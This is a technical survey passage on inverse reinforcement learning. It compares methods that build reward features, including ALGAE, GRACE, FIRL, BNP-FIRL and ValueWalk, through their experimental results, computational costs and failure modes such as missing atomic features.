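MMPBoost also builds features from the differences between planned and demonstrated paths, but its classifier uses only the recorded feature vectors. If a laptop and an apple lie side by side, the classifier cannot tell from the paths which one the person wanted to avoid. A language model can guess that it was the laptop, because spilled coffee ruins laptops but does little to apples. This knowledge replaces the extra demonstrations otherwise needed to tell the two explanations apart. It can also mislead, and Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations agree with what the person wants.

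The tests of ALGAE used GPT-4o, in simulated 5 × 5 grids and on a simulated JACO arm carrying a cup of coffee. Each task had one feature to discover. Two of the comparison methods also used the language model but did not show it a failed path. In the first, the model chose all the features and IRL fitted their weights. In the second, the model chose the weights too. The scores below come from tests in which the relevant object had moved since training. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

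| Preference | ALGAE | Model lists features, IRL fits weights | Model chooses features and weights | Weights on the raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: avoid the stove | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Grid: avoid lava | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Grid: visit the water | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Arm: not over the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
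| Arm: keep the cup low | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Arm: keep the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Arm: keep away from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Learning weights on the raw state transferred about as badly as choosing a path at random. ALGAE solved the grids and the laptop task, but did much worse on the other three arm tasks. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beat the other methods on every feature, but on the preference for keeping away from the person it tied with the language model's own reward. When the goal moved instead of the person, the scores for this preference were 0.66 for ALGAE and 0.67 for the model's own reward. The standard errors over three runs are as large as 0.15.

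They also tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each of three chores: fetching a watering can, watering a plant, and throwing away a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. The scene also contained an apple and a towel. ALGAE's lead was larger here than in simulation. To avoid accidents, the researchers allowed only robot poses around safe zones, which probably prevented the worst failures of all the methods.

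### Plausible features that do not matter

The methods that asked for a reward up front tended to produce many irrelevant features. On Spot, the language model included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene. Each feature is plausible, since a robot might need to avoid any of the objects, but most are distractors. Three demonstrations give IRL little evidence for setting their weights to zero. A person who writes a long list of atomic features causes the same problem, which FIRL and BNP-FIRL address by selecting features from the list.

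ALGAE limits the list of features by adding one at a time and stopping once the planned path matches the demonstration. But in the simulated experiments, the stopping test compared the two paths using the true features, which are unavailable outside an experiment. The other methods that used the language model had no such test, so part of ALGAE's advantage may come from stopping at the right moment. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the robot's path instead, but leave testing this to future work.

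Like MMPBoost, ALGAE never removes a feature, so a wrong first guess stays in the list and only its weight can shrink.

The prompts also contain some hand design. The grid prompt specifies a feature that code can compute from the agent's position relative to visible objects, and this description fits all three features to be found. The arm prompt mentions a fragile ceramic cup that may slip, and includes a question about how the robot's position and orientation might affect the delivery of coffee. The prompt for Spot suggests relative positions, rotations and a "force field" around an object. Writing these hints takes much less work than writing a list of features, but they still guide the model toward certain kinds of feature. Most of them don't cover features such as speed or the order in which the robot does things.

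### GRACE: evolving a reward program

ALGAE's reward is still a weighted sum. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole reward as a Python function that takes a state and returns a number. The program contains the features, the conditions that combine them and the weights, so there is no separate fitting step. IRL methods that learn neural rewards adjust them by gradient descent, which does not work on program text. GRACE uses an evolutionary search instead:

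1. Collect trajectories from the expert and from an agent that acts at random.
2. Show the language model some of the expert's trajectories and ask for a first set of reward functions.
3. Score each function by how well it separates the expert's states from the others.
4. Pick some functions, favouring high scores. For each one, give the model the code, some states it scores badly and the rewards it gives them, and ask for a better version.
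5. Keep the best of the old and new functions and return to step 4, for up to 100 generations.
6. Train an agent on the best function, add the agent's trajectories to the non-expert data, and search again.

The score comes from adversarial imitation learning:

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the agent's action. D(s) estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. Both terms are at most zero, so f cannot be positive. The "fitness of 1.0" that Sapora and colleagues report must therefore be a different measure. They explain it as giving every expert state a higher reward than every other state.

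### GRACE on grid rooms, walking robots and a phone

The first test was BabyAI, a set of small grid rooms in which an agent follows an instruction such as going to the red ball. GRACE learned from 8 expert trajectories per level, while the comparison method, GAIL, learned from 2,000 because with 8 it almost never succeeded on most levels. The researchers trained a new agent on each learned reward and, for comparison, on the true reward, which rewards only success. The table gives success rates on some of the 20 levels and the average over all 20.

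| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories | GRACE, 8 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door described by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Move two balls to the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
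| Average of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

GRACE could beat the true reward because its programs also give small rewards for getting closer to the target. CR-IRL's reward had the same advantage in the taxi task.

BabyAI's code may have been in the language model's training data, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels, marked in the table. Even agents trained on the true reward failed on two of them, so those levels provide little evidence about GRACE. On the third, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. One informative level is not enough to tell how much GRACE's success with 8 demonstrations depends on the language model's familiarity with the benchmark.

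A reward that separates the training states perfectly can still be wrong. On the level with two doors, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. On the level with two balls, some rewards only checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both, regardless of where it dropped them. A random agent rarely gets far enough to make these mistakes, so the training data contain few states that would reveal the error in the reward. Sapora and colleagues write that one relevant counterexample corrects it. The agents trained in step 6 could supply such counterexamples, but the researchers skipped that step in the BabyAI and phone experiments.

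They used ten rounds of it for four simulated walking robots. The table gives average returns under the true reward.

| Robot | Agent trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
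| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The two language models gave similar results. GRACE performed about as well as the adversarial methods on the first two robots, somewhat better on Ant, and worse on Humanoid, which has the most state variables. The researchers suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the model.

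The language model can apply little background knowledge here because it sees numbered variables without descriptions. It wrote helper functions that compare each variable's average and spread in the expert's data with those in the rest of the data. This is similar to the statistical selection of polynomial terms by Baimukashev and colleagues, except that a language model chooses the form of the terms.

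The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on an Android phone, 12 for setting a timer and 8 each for starting and pausing the stopwatch. About 800 trajectories from other apps served as the non-expert data. GRACE again separated the two groups perfectly, but telling the clock app from other apps is much easier than telling whether a timer was set correctly.

### Reading a reward program

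The program for the timer adds 0.2 to the reward when the timer tab is open and up to 0.7 more as the agent enters the correct digits. It gives a reward of 100 when all the digits are correct, even if the timer isn't running. If the instruction contains no number, it defaults to 60 seconds. Either of these last two rules might be wrong for a particular user, but someone reading the program can see them and change them.

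For BabyAI, an early program gave the full reward when the target object was no longer visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. After many generations, the program gave it only if the cell directly in front of the agent held an object of the right type and colour. This is a composite feature much like FIRL's, except that the language model also wrote the atomic tests. In all other states with a visible target, the reward was 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of cells to the nearest target.

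Comments in the code can mislead. In the program for Hopper, the comments describe a strong bonus when either of two state variables is negative, because the expert's values usually are. But for each variable x, the code adds 2·min(0, x) and subtracts 2·max(0, x), which together equal −2|x|, so it penalises negative values as much as positive ones. Someone who read only the comments would think the robot should make these variables as negative as possible.

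### Other rewards written or learned with language models

Language models also write reward code without demonstrations. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this work to Eureka, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a reward program using summaries of how training went. Sapora and colleagues point out that Eureka evaluates the programs with the true reward, so it helps an agent learn a known task but does not infer an unknown one. Of the later methods in the survey, CARD improves the code from recorded trajectories without training an agent after every change, and PROF works when the agent cannot practise at all. Another method generates reward functions from videos of a task, which is closer to IRL.

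Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply IRL to language models. Their method, PARED, learns a reward for answers from examples that experts wrote. A small classifier learns to tell these examples from the model's own answers using only a few features of each answer as a whole, which keeps the reward explicit and easy to interpret. The reward improved results both for choosing among several answers and as a signal for further training. A single model could also learn to adapt its answers to different audiences.

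### A person's teaching or a model's knowledge

FERL and ALGAE both taught the same type of robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop. In FERL, the feature comes from a person who spends time moving the arm. In ALGAE, it comes from a language model that reads coordinates, including a set labeled "laptop", and writes a distance function.

By moving the arm, a person can convey details that general knowledge does not include, such as the exact distance at which they feel comfortable, or how much more room they want in front of them than at their side. But some features are hard to demonstrate this way. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort, for example, is so abstract that a person may not know how to show it, and that strict limits, which switch on suddenly, would be cumbersome to teach with traces. A language model could write a strict limit in one line of code.

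All three methods start from a state that already describes the relevant objects. FERL's input included the laptop's position, which the researchers assumed they knew. In BabyAI, numbers give the type and colour of the object in every cell. On Spot, image-recognition models found and named the objects before the language model received any input. If the image-recognition models had missed the textbook, no feature could have referred to it.

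Reward code is still hard to write when the input is raw images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for walking to a cat. They propose letting the program call trained image classifiers, or putting a small neural network inside the program for the hard part and tuning that network on the demonstrations.

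## Costs in design effort, demonstrations and computation

Methods that build reward features require less design work from a person but more demonstrations and computation. The table compares ten of them. The demonstration counts are the numbers used in each method's own experiments, not the minimum it needs. The last column names the step that takes the most computation, judging by the algorithm's description.

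| Method | A person supplies | The algorithm builds | Needs a model of the environment? | Demonstrations used | Most expensive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPBoost | numerical features of each cell, a planner, a loss | classifiers, added as features | yes, a map | 301 stretches of driving | replanning every demonstrated path, many times per round |
| FIRL | yes/no atomic features | a tree whose leaves are conjunctions | yes | 4 to 128 paths of 8 steps | a quadratic program over all states in each round |
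| GPIRL | numerical or yes/no features | a relevance weight per feature and a smooth reward | yes | 4 to 128 paths of 8 steps | a matrix inversion and a planning run per step |
| BNP-FIRL | yes/no atomic features | overlapping conjunctions and their weights | yes | 50 paths of 20 steps, or 400 taxi trips | solving the MDP after each proposed change |
| CR-IRL | a family of policies that fits the expert | functions of state and action | no | 20 to 100 trajectories | matrix decompositions, without planning |
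| Polynomial selection | meaningful state variables | products of up to three variables | no, but a simulator | 100 or 150 trajectories | training an agent in every round |
| BASIS | practice tasks with known rewards | features inside a neural network | no, but practice in it | 100 to 10,000 in the fruit test | training on the practice tasks |
| FERL | about 10 traces per feature | one small neural network per feature | yes, to plan paths | one push, or a few demonstrations | the person's teaching time |
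| ALGAE | a text about the task | code for each feature | yes, to plan paths | 3 per chore on the real robot | language-model calls and planning |
| GRACE | a description of the state | a complete reward program | no, but a simulator | 8 per grid level | about 2,000 language-model calls per walking robot |

### Writing the list of atomic features

The number of atomic features overstates the work of supplying them. Objectworld with four colours has 128, but a person only has to write one function for the distance to the nearest object of a given colour and loop it over the four colours and 32 thresholds. The 31 atomic features on the highway come from six measurements (speed, lane and four distances), and the 18 in the taxi study come from five properties of roads and turns. The list can include every threshold, so the person does not have to guess which one matters. The difficult part is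 thinking of the right measurements and, outside a simulator, obtaining them.

GPIRL can do without the thresholds, and Levine and colleagues also ran it directly on the continuous distances.

A person must also choose the algorithm's settings. For BNP-FIRL, these are α, β₁, β₂, the confidence η, the prior on the weights and the typical size of a proposed weight change. Choi and Kim consider it an advantage that the prior can incorporate domain knowledge, but they do not report the settings they used. FIRL has fewer settings, mainly the margin ε and the rule for when to stop splitting.

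### How many MDPs one sweep solves

BNP-FIRL spends most of its running time solving MDPs, because each proposed change needs a new likelihood, which requires solving an MDP. Value iteration, a standard way to do this, repeatedly recomputes the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. One pass over a 32 × 32 objectworld takes about 25,600 multiplications, for 1,024 states, five actions per state and up to five next states per action. Each pass multiplies the error by γ, so at γ = 0.9 it takes 66 passes to shrink the error a thousandfold. At that precision, one likelihood takes about 1.7 million multiplications.

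A Gibbs step compares two values of a yes/no variable. The program already has the likelihood of the current value, so it needs to compute at most one new likelihood per step. A Metropolis–Hastings proposal also needs one. With M atomic features and K composite features, the likelihood computations in a sweep add up as follows.

| Operation | New likelihoods, at most | Objectworld (M = 128, K = 4) | Taxi (M = 18, K = 9) |
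|---|---|---|---|
| Switch atomic features on or off (x) | M | 128 | 18 |
| Negate atomic features (U) | MK | 512 | 162 |
| Add or remove atomic features (Z) | MK | 512 | 162 |
| Propose new composite features | M | 128 | 18 |
| Change weights (w) | K | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 2M + 2MK + K | 1,284 | 369 |

In objectworld, computing the 1,284 likelihoods in one sweep takes about 2.2 billion multiplications. One core of a modern processor can do that in a few seconds, so 1,000 sweeps would take about an hour.

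The taxi data require much more computation, although the sweep has fewer steps. Every trip has its own MDP over the 20,531 road segments, so with 400 trips in a training set, computing one likelihood may require solving 400 MDPs, and one sweep may require solving 147,600. If each MDP took 10 milliseconds to solve, a sweep would take 25 minutes and 1,000 sweeps would take 17 days on one core. Choi and Kim report neither running times nor the number of sweeps.

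### Evaluations the sampler can skip

The program can avoid most of this work, because many changes leave the reward as it was:

- Negating an atomic feature has no effect in a composite feature that does not contain it, or if x has switched the atomic feature off.
- Adding or removing an atomic feature has no effect while x has it switched off.
- Switching an atomic feature on or off has no effect if no composite feature contains it.
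- A proposal of zero new composite features changes nothing. With α = 1 and M = 128, more than 99% of proposals are of this kind.
- A new composite feature whose only atomic feature is switched off adds a constant, which doesn't affect the likelihood.

The program can also compare the old and new columns of Φ before planning. Adding "closer than 9" to a formula that already requires "closer than 3" to the same colour produces an identical column. Comparing 1,024 entries takes very little computation.

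The best objectworld sample that Choi and Kim printed uses three atomic features in eight places. If x has switched on only those three, a sweep takes at most 128 + 8 + 12 + 3 + 4 = 155 likelihood evaluations instead of 1,284. The nine taxi formulas use 11 atomic features in 16 places, so by the same count a sweep takes at most 153 evaluations instead of 369. Each evaluation requires solving one MDP for each of 400 destinations, so a sweep still involves about 61,000 MDPs.

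Planning can also start from the values computed for the previous reward. Changing one formula usually alters the reward in only some states, so value iteration starts closer to the solution and needs fewer passes.

### FIRL and gradient methods

FIRL solves far fewer problems than BNP-FIRL, but larger ones. Its quadratic program for a 32 × 32 objectworld has 2,048 unknowns. An interior-point solver, a common choice for such programs, typically takes a few dozen steps and solves a system of linear equations at each one. If the solver treats the system as dense, each step takes about 3 billion multiplications, so 30 steps take as much computation as 40 full BNP-FIRL sweeps. Most of the coefficients are zero because each state leads only to its neighbours, and a solver that exploits this needs much less computation.

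The fitting step takes little computation by comparison. Choosing the splits for one level of the tree requires testing 128 atomic features on 1,024 states, about 131,000 checks. If the algorithm also computes an optimal policy before deciding whether to split a group, as in Yoshinaga and Arai's pseudocode, a tree with 21 leaves requires 41 policies, one for each leaf and each inner node. A round of FIRL therefore solves dozens of MDPs, whereas a sweep of BNP-FIRL can solve more than a thousand.

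FIRL loses this advantage as the state space grows. With ten times as many states, value iteration takes about ten times as much computation, while solving a dense linear system takes a thousand times as much.

Linear maximum entropy IRL, GPIRL and neural-network rewards (the common alternative today) are all trained by following a gradient. Each training step in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* solves the MDP once and computes how often the resulting policy visits each state. The difference between these visits and the expert's is used to compute the gradient for all parameters, so the number of planning runs per step does not depend on the number of features. The yes/no variables in BNP-FIRL have no such gradient, so it has to try them one at a time.

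### How much information a demonstrated step carries

Faster computers do not help if the demonstrations contain too little information to identify the right formula. If a reward depends on a single conjunction of two atomic features out of 128, there are 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 possible pairs. Each feature may be negated or not, which gives 32,512 conjunctions. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 32,512, or about 15 bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

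Each recorded step shows the expert's choice among five actions, which gives at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, so at least seven steps are necessary. The state that follows gives no further information about the reward, because the transition probabilities are known and do not depend on the reward.

Real demonstrations carry far less than the maximum of 2.3 bits per step, which is reached only if the formulas still under consideration predict all five actions equally often. When they all predict the same action, observing it rules out none of them. This happens whenever the expert crosses an area with no objects nearby or stays in the best cell after reaching it. A path that ends with ten steps in that cell therefore contains hardly more information than one that ends with two.

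Expert mistakes further lower the maximum information a step can carry about the reward. If the expert picks a random action 20% of the time, as in Choi and Kim's noisy tests, the best action has a probability of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. The next action would then have 0.95 bits of uncertainty even if the reward were known exactly, so a step carries at most 2.32 − 0.95 = 1.37 bits about the reward.

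Atomic features also resemble each other. "Closer than 3" and "closer than 4" differ only in a narrow ring of cells around each object, so demonstrations can distinguish them only through choices that depend on that ring. If the remaining formulas predict different actions in only one of every 20 visited states, the noisy expert provides at most 0.07 bits per step on average, and collecting 15 bits takes at least 220 steps. The true objectworld reward also has a second conjunction and two weights, which take more steps to identify.

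These figures fit the experiments. In the tests by Levine and colleagues, four paths of 8 steps could have carried 74 bits, but GPIRL needed 16 paths, or 128 steps, to learn rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Choi and Kim's 50 paths provide 1,000 steps, which allows for some repetition and noise.

Doubling the number of atomic features from 128 to 256 raises the information needed to identify a two-term conjunction only from 15 to 17 bits, but it roughly doubles the computation, from 1,284 to 2,564 likelihoods per sweep with K = 4. Adding terms to the formula requires a larger increase in data, since identifying a conjunction of three terms takes 21 bits even with 128 atomic features.

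### Sampling values instead of rewards

The planning run inside every likelihood slows down Bayesian IRL in general. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the values Q(s, a) and computes the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. If an action is worth 10 and leads with certainty to a state worth 8, then at γ = 0.9 its reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Finding the values from the rewards takes many passes over the states, but finding the rewards from the values takes one.

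ValueWalk computes the likelihood directly from the values and the prior from the rewards. Changing variables from rewards to values multiplies the prior by a correction factor, a determinant that ValueWalk has to recompute only when the optimal policy changes. Leaving out this factor made no significant difference to the samples. Because the calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the gradient to propose distant but still probable samples.

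Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, the original sampler for Bayesian IRL, and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective sample on small grids. Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so the number of effective samples is smaller than the number drawn.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
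| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

When the grid grew from 36 to 144 states, PolicyWalk became 27 times slower, while ValueWalk's speed barely changed. On the smallest grid, where the researchers compared the samples directly, the two methods produced matching distributions of rewards.

These times do not apply to BNP-FIRL. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk sample a separate reward for every state or every pair of state and action, while BNP-FIRL samples a few weights and a set of yes/no variables. BNP-FIRL also cannot simply adopt the reversal, because arbitrary values almost always imply a reward with a different number in every state, and four composite features can express at most 16 different rewards. To stay within that limit, a sampler would have to compute the values from the formulas, which again means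 solving the MDP. ValueWalk's gradients could speed up the sampling of the weights, but the weights account for only 4 of the 1,284 likelihoods in an objectworld sweep.

A compromise would be to let the reward differ from Φw and penalise the difference. FIRL's quadratic program already does this, and it needs no planning run because it solves for rewards and values together.

ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three control tasks with continuous states, it ran for 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, a faster approximate method. AVRIL assumes that the uncertainty about each reward follows a normal distribution, and it keeps only a single estimate of the values. On the 3 × 3 grid, this made its reward distributions far too narrow, so they gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle. With 15 demonstrated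 trajectories, both methods came close to the expert on the control tasks, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so, which means its extra computation replaced some of the demonstrations.

Another way to avoid repeated planning is to give up the distribution over rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) starts from the maximum entropy model, where the task is to find a reward and a value function that are consistent with each other and make the observed actions as probable as possible. It replaces the usual inner loops with standard prediction problems. One could fit a regression tree to the resulting reward and use the leaves as features, but the tree would reproduce any irrelevant variation in that reward, because the method lacks FIRL's loop, which in each round pulls the reward towards one that the current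 features can express.

### Running the sampler in parallel

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* tests how much several processors can speed up a related sampler. The sampler groups the demonstrations by expert and fits one set of reward weights per group. Computing each likelihood requires planning, as in BNP-FIRL. The program gives each worker process a share of the demonstrations, runs one sweep on each share and merges the results.

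The researchers timed 100 sweeps on a 10 × 10 objectworld with 20 demonstrations from two kinds of expert. They measured accuracy with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the program groups the demonstrations perfectly by expert and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Workers | Seconds | Speedup | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
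| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The speedup peaked at 4.79 with 8 workers, but by then the grouping was nearly random. The merging step caused this, because each worker adjusts its own copy of the reward weights and the program treats two sets as the same expert only if they agree to within 0.000001. After a few independent changes the copies no longer match that closely, so with 16 workers the program counted 16 to 18 experts instead of two. The error in the weights stayed about the same. The researchers propose having one process update the weights and send them to the others, but have not yet tested this.

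In the model with several experts, the program can assign each demonstration to an expert independently while the weights stay fixed. BNP-FIRL would have to divide the work differently, because all its yes/no variables shape the same reward, and the effect of changing one depends on the current values of the rest. The planning needed to compute a single likelihood is easier to divide. On the taxi data, 400 processors could each solve the MDP for one destination, and the results could be combined without any approximation.

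### Features that do not tell the experts apart

The same researchers also tried three kinds of expert. The first seeks red objects and avoids blue ones, the second does the opposite, and the third seeks black objects and avoids green ones. With 30 demonstrations, the index reached only 0.58, and changing the model's settings did not raise it. The researchers found that none of the grid's five randomly placed objects was blue, so the second expert could only avoid red, which looked much like the third expert's behaviour.

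They then checked 20 other random grids and found only one with red, blue and black objects. The index on that grid was 0.48, no better than before. The second and third experts still took similar paths, and the sampler repeatedly merged them. The researchers conclude that having every colour on the grid is necessary but not sufficient for recovery, which also depends on how much the experts' behaviour differs.

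This conclusion rests on only two grids, and part of the problem may lie in the sampler. In a separate test with only two experts, the sampler found three or four groups after 300 sweeps and needed 500 to separate the experts perfectly. But no sampler could make up for the missing blue object. An atomic feature that has the same value in every state of the training environment provides no information, so BNP-FIRL would have no reason to include a test for blue objects in a formula. On a new map with blue objects, an agent with the learned reward would ignore them.

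### When a needed atomic feature is missing

FIRL and BNP-FIRL give no warning if the list lacks a property that matters to the expert. Suppose the objectworld list contains no tests for colour 2. In the earlier example of 100 cells, the test for colour 1 puts the 20 cells with reward −2 and the 10 cells with reward 1 into one group with an average reward of −1. An agent with that reward would stay out of the group and earn 0. The expert, once in a cell near both colours, earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9.

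If FIRL's stopping rule compares policies, it would not stop at this reward, because the resulting policy contradicts the demonstrations. It would keep splitting the tree on the available tests, such as the distances to colours 3 and 4. Several distances together often single out a small patch of cells, so some combination will probably separate the 10 good cells from the 20 bad ones on the training map. The reward then fits the demonstrations well but fails on the next map, where colours 3 and 4 are in other places.

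BNP-FIRL can also treat the expert's unexplained moves as mistakes, since the softmax model allows for them. At the prior odds of 1 to 127, adding one more atomic feature to a formula requires about 7 bits of evidence. The sampler will therefore tend to leave the behaviour unexplained when there are few demonstrations. Many demonstrations provide enough evidence to justify substitute formulas, so more data can make the learned reward more misleading on new maps.

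A missing threshold can also do damage. Around an isolated object, "closer than 2" holds in 9 cells and "closer than 3" in 25. If the list lacks "closer than 2" for colour 2 and the sampler falls back on "closer than 3", the learned bonus also covers 16 cells where the true reward is −2 if colour 1 is near, and an agent may settle in one of them. Falling back on "closer than 1" would be safer, because the bonus would cover only the object's own cell. A person can avoid this problem by including every threshold, since a loop generates them.

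Testing the reward on demonstrations from a map not used in learning can reveal a missing feature. Bajgar and colleagues scored each method by the probability it gave to the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories, which does not require knowing the true reward. A much lower score on the new map can mean that an atomic feature is missing or that there were too few demonstrations to pick the right formula. Adding demonstrations from several maps helps to distinguish these causes, because the score on new maps should rise if the formulas were wrong only for lack of data. If it stays low, someone has to find out what the expert is responding to and add it to the list of atomic features.
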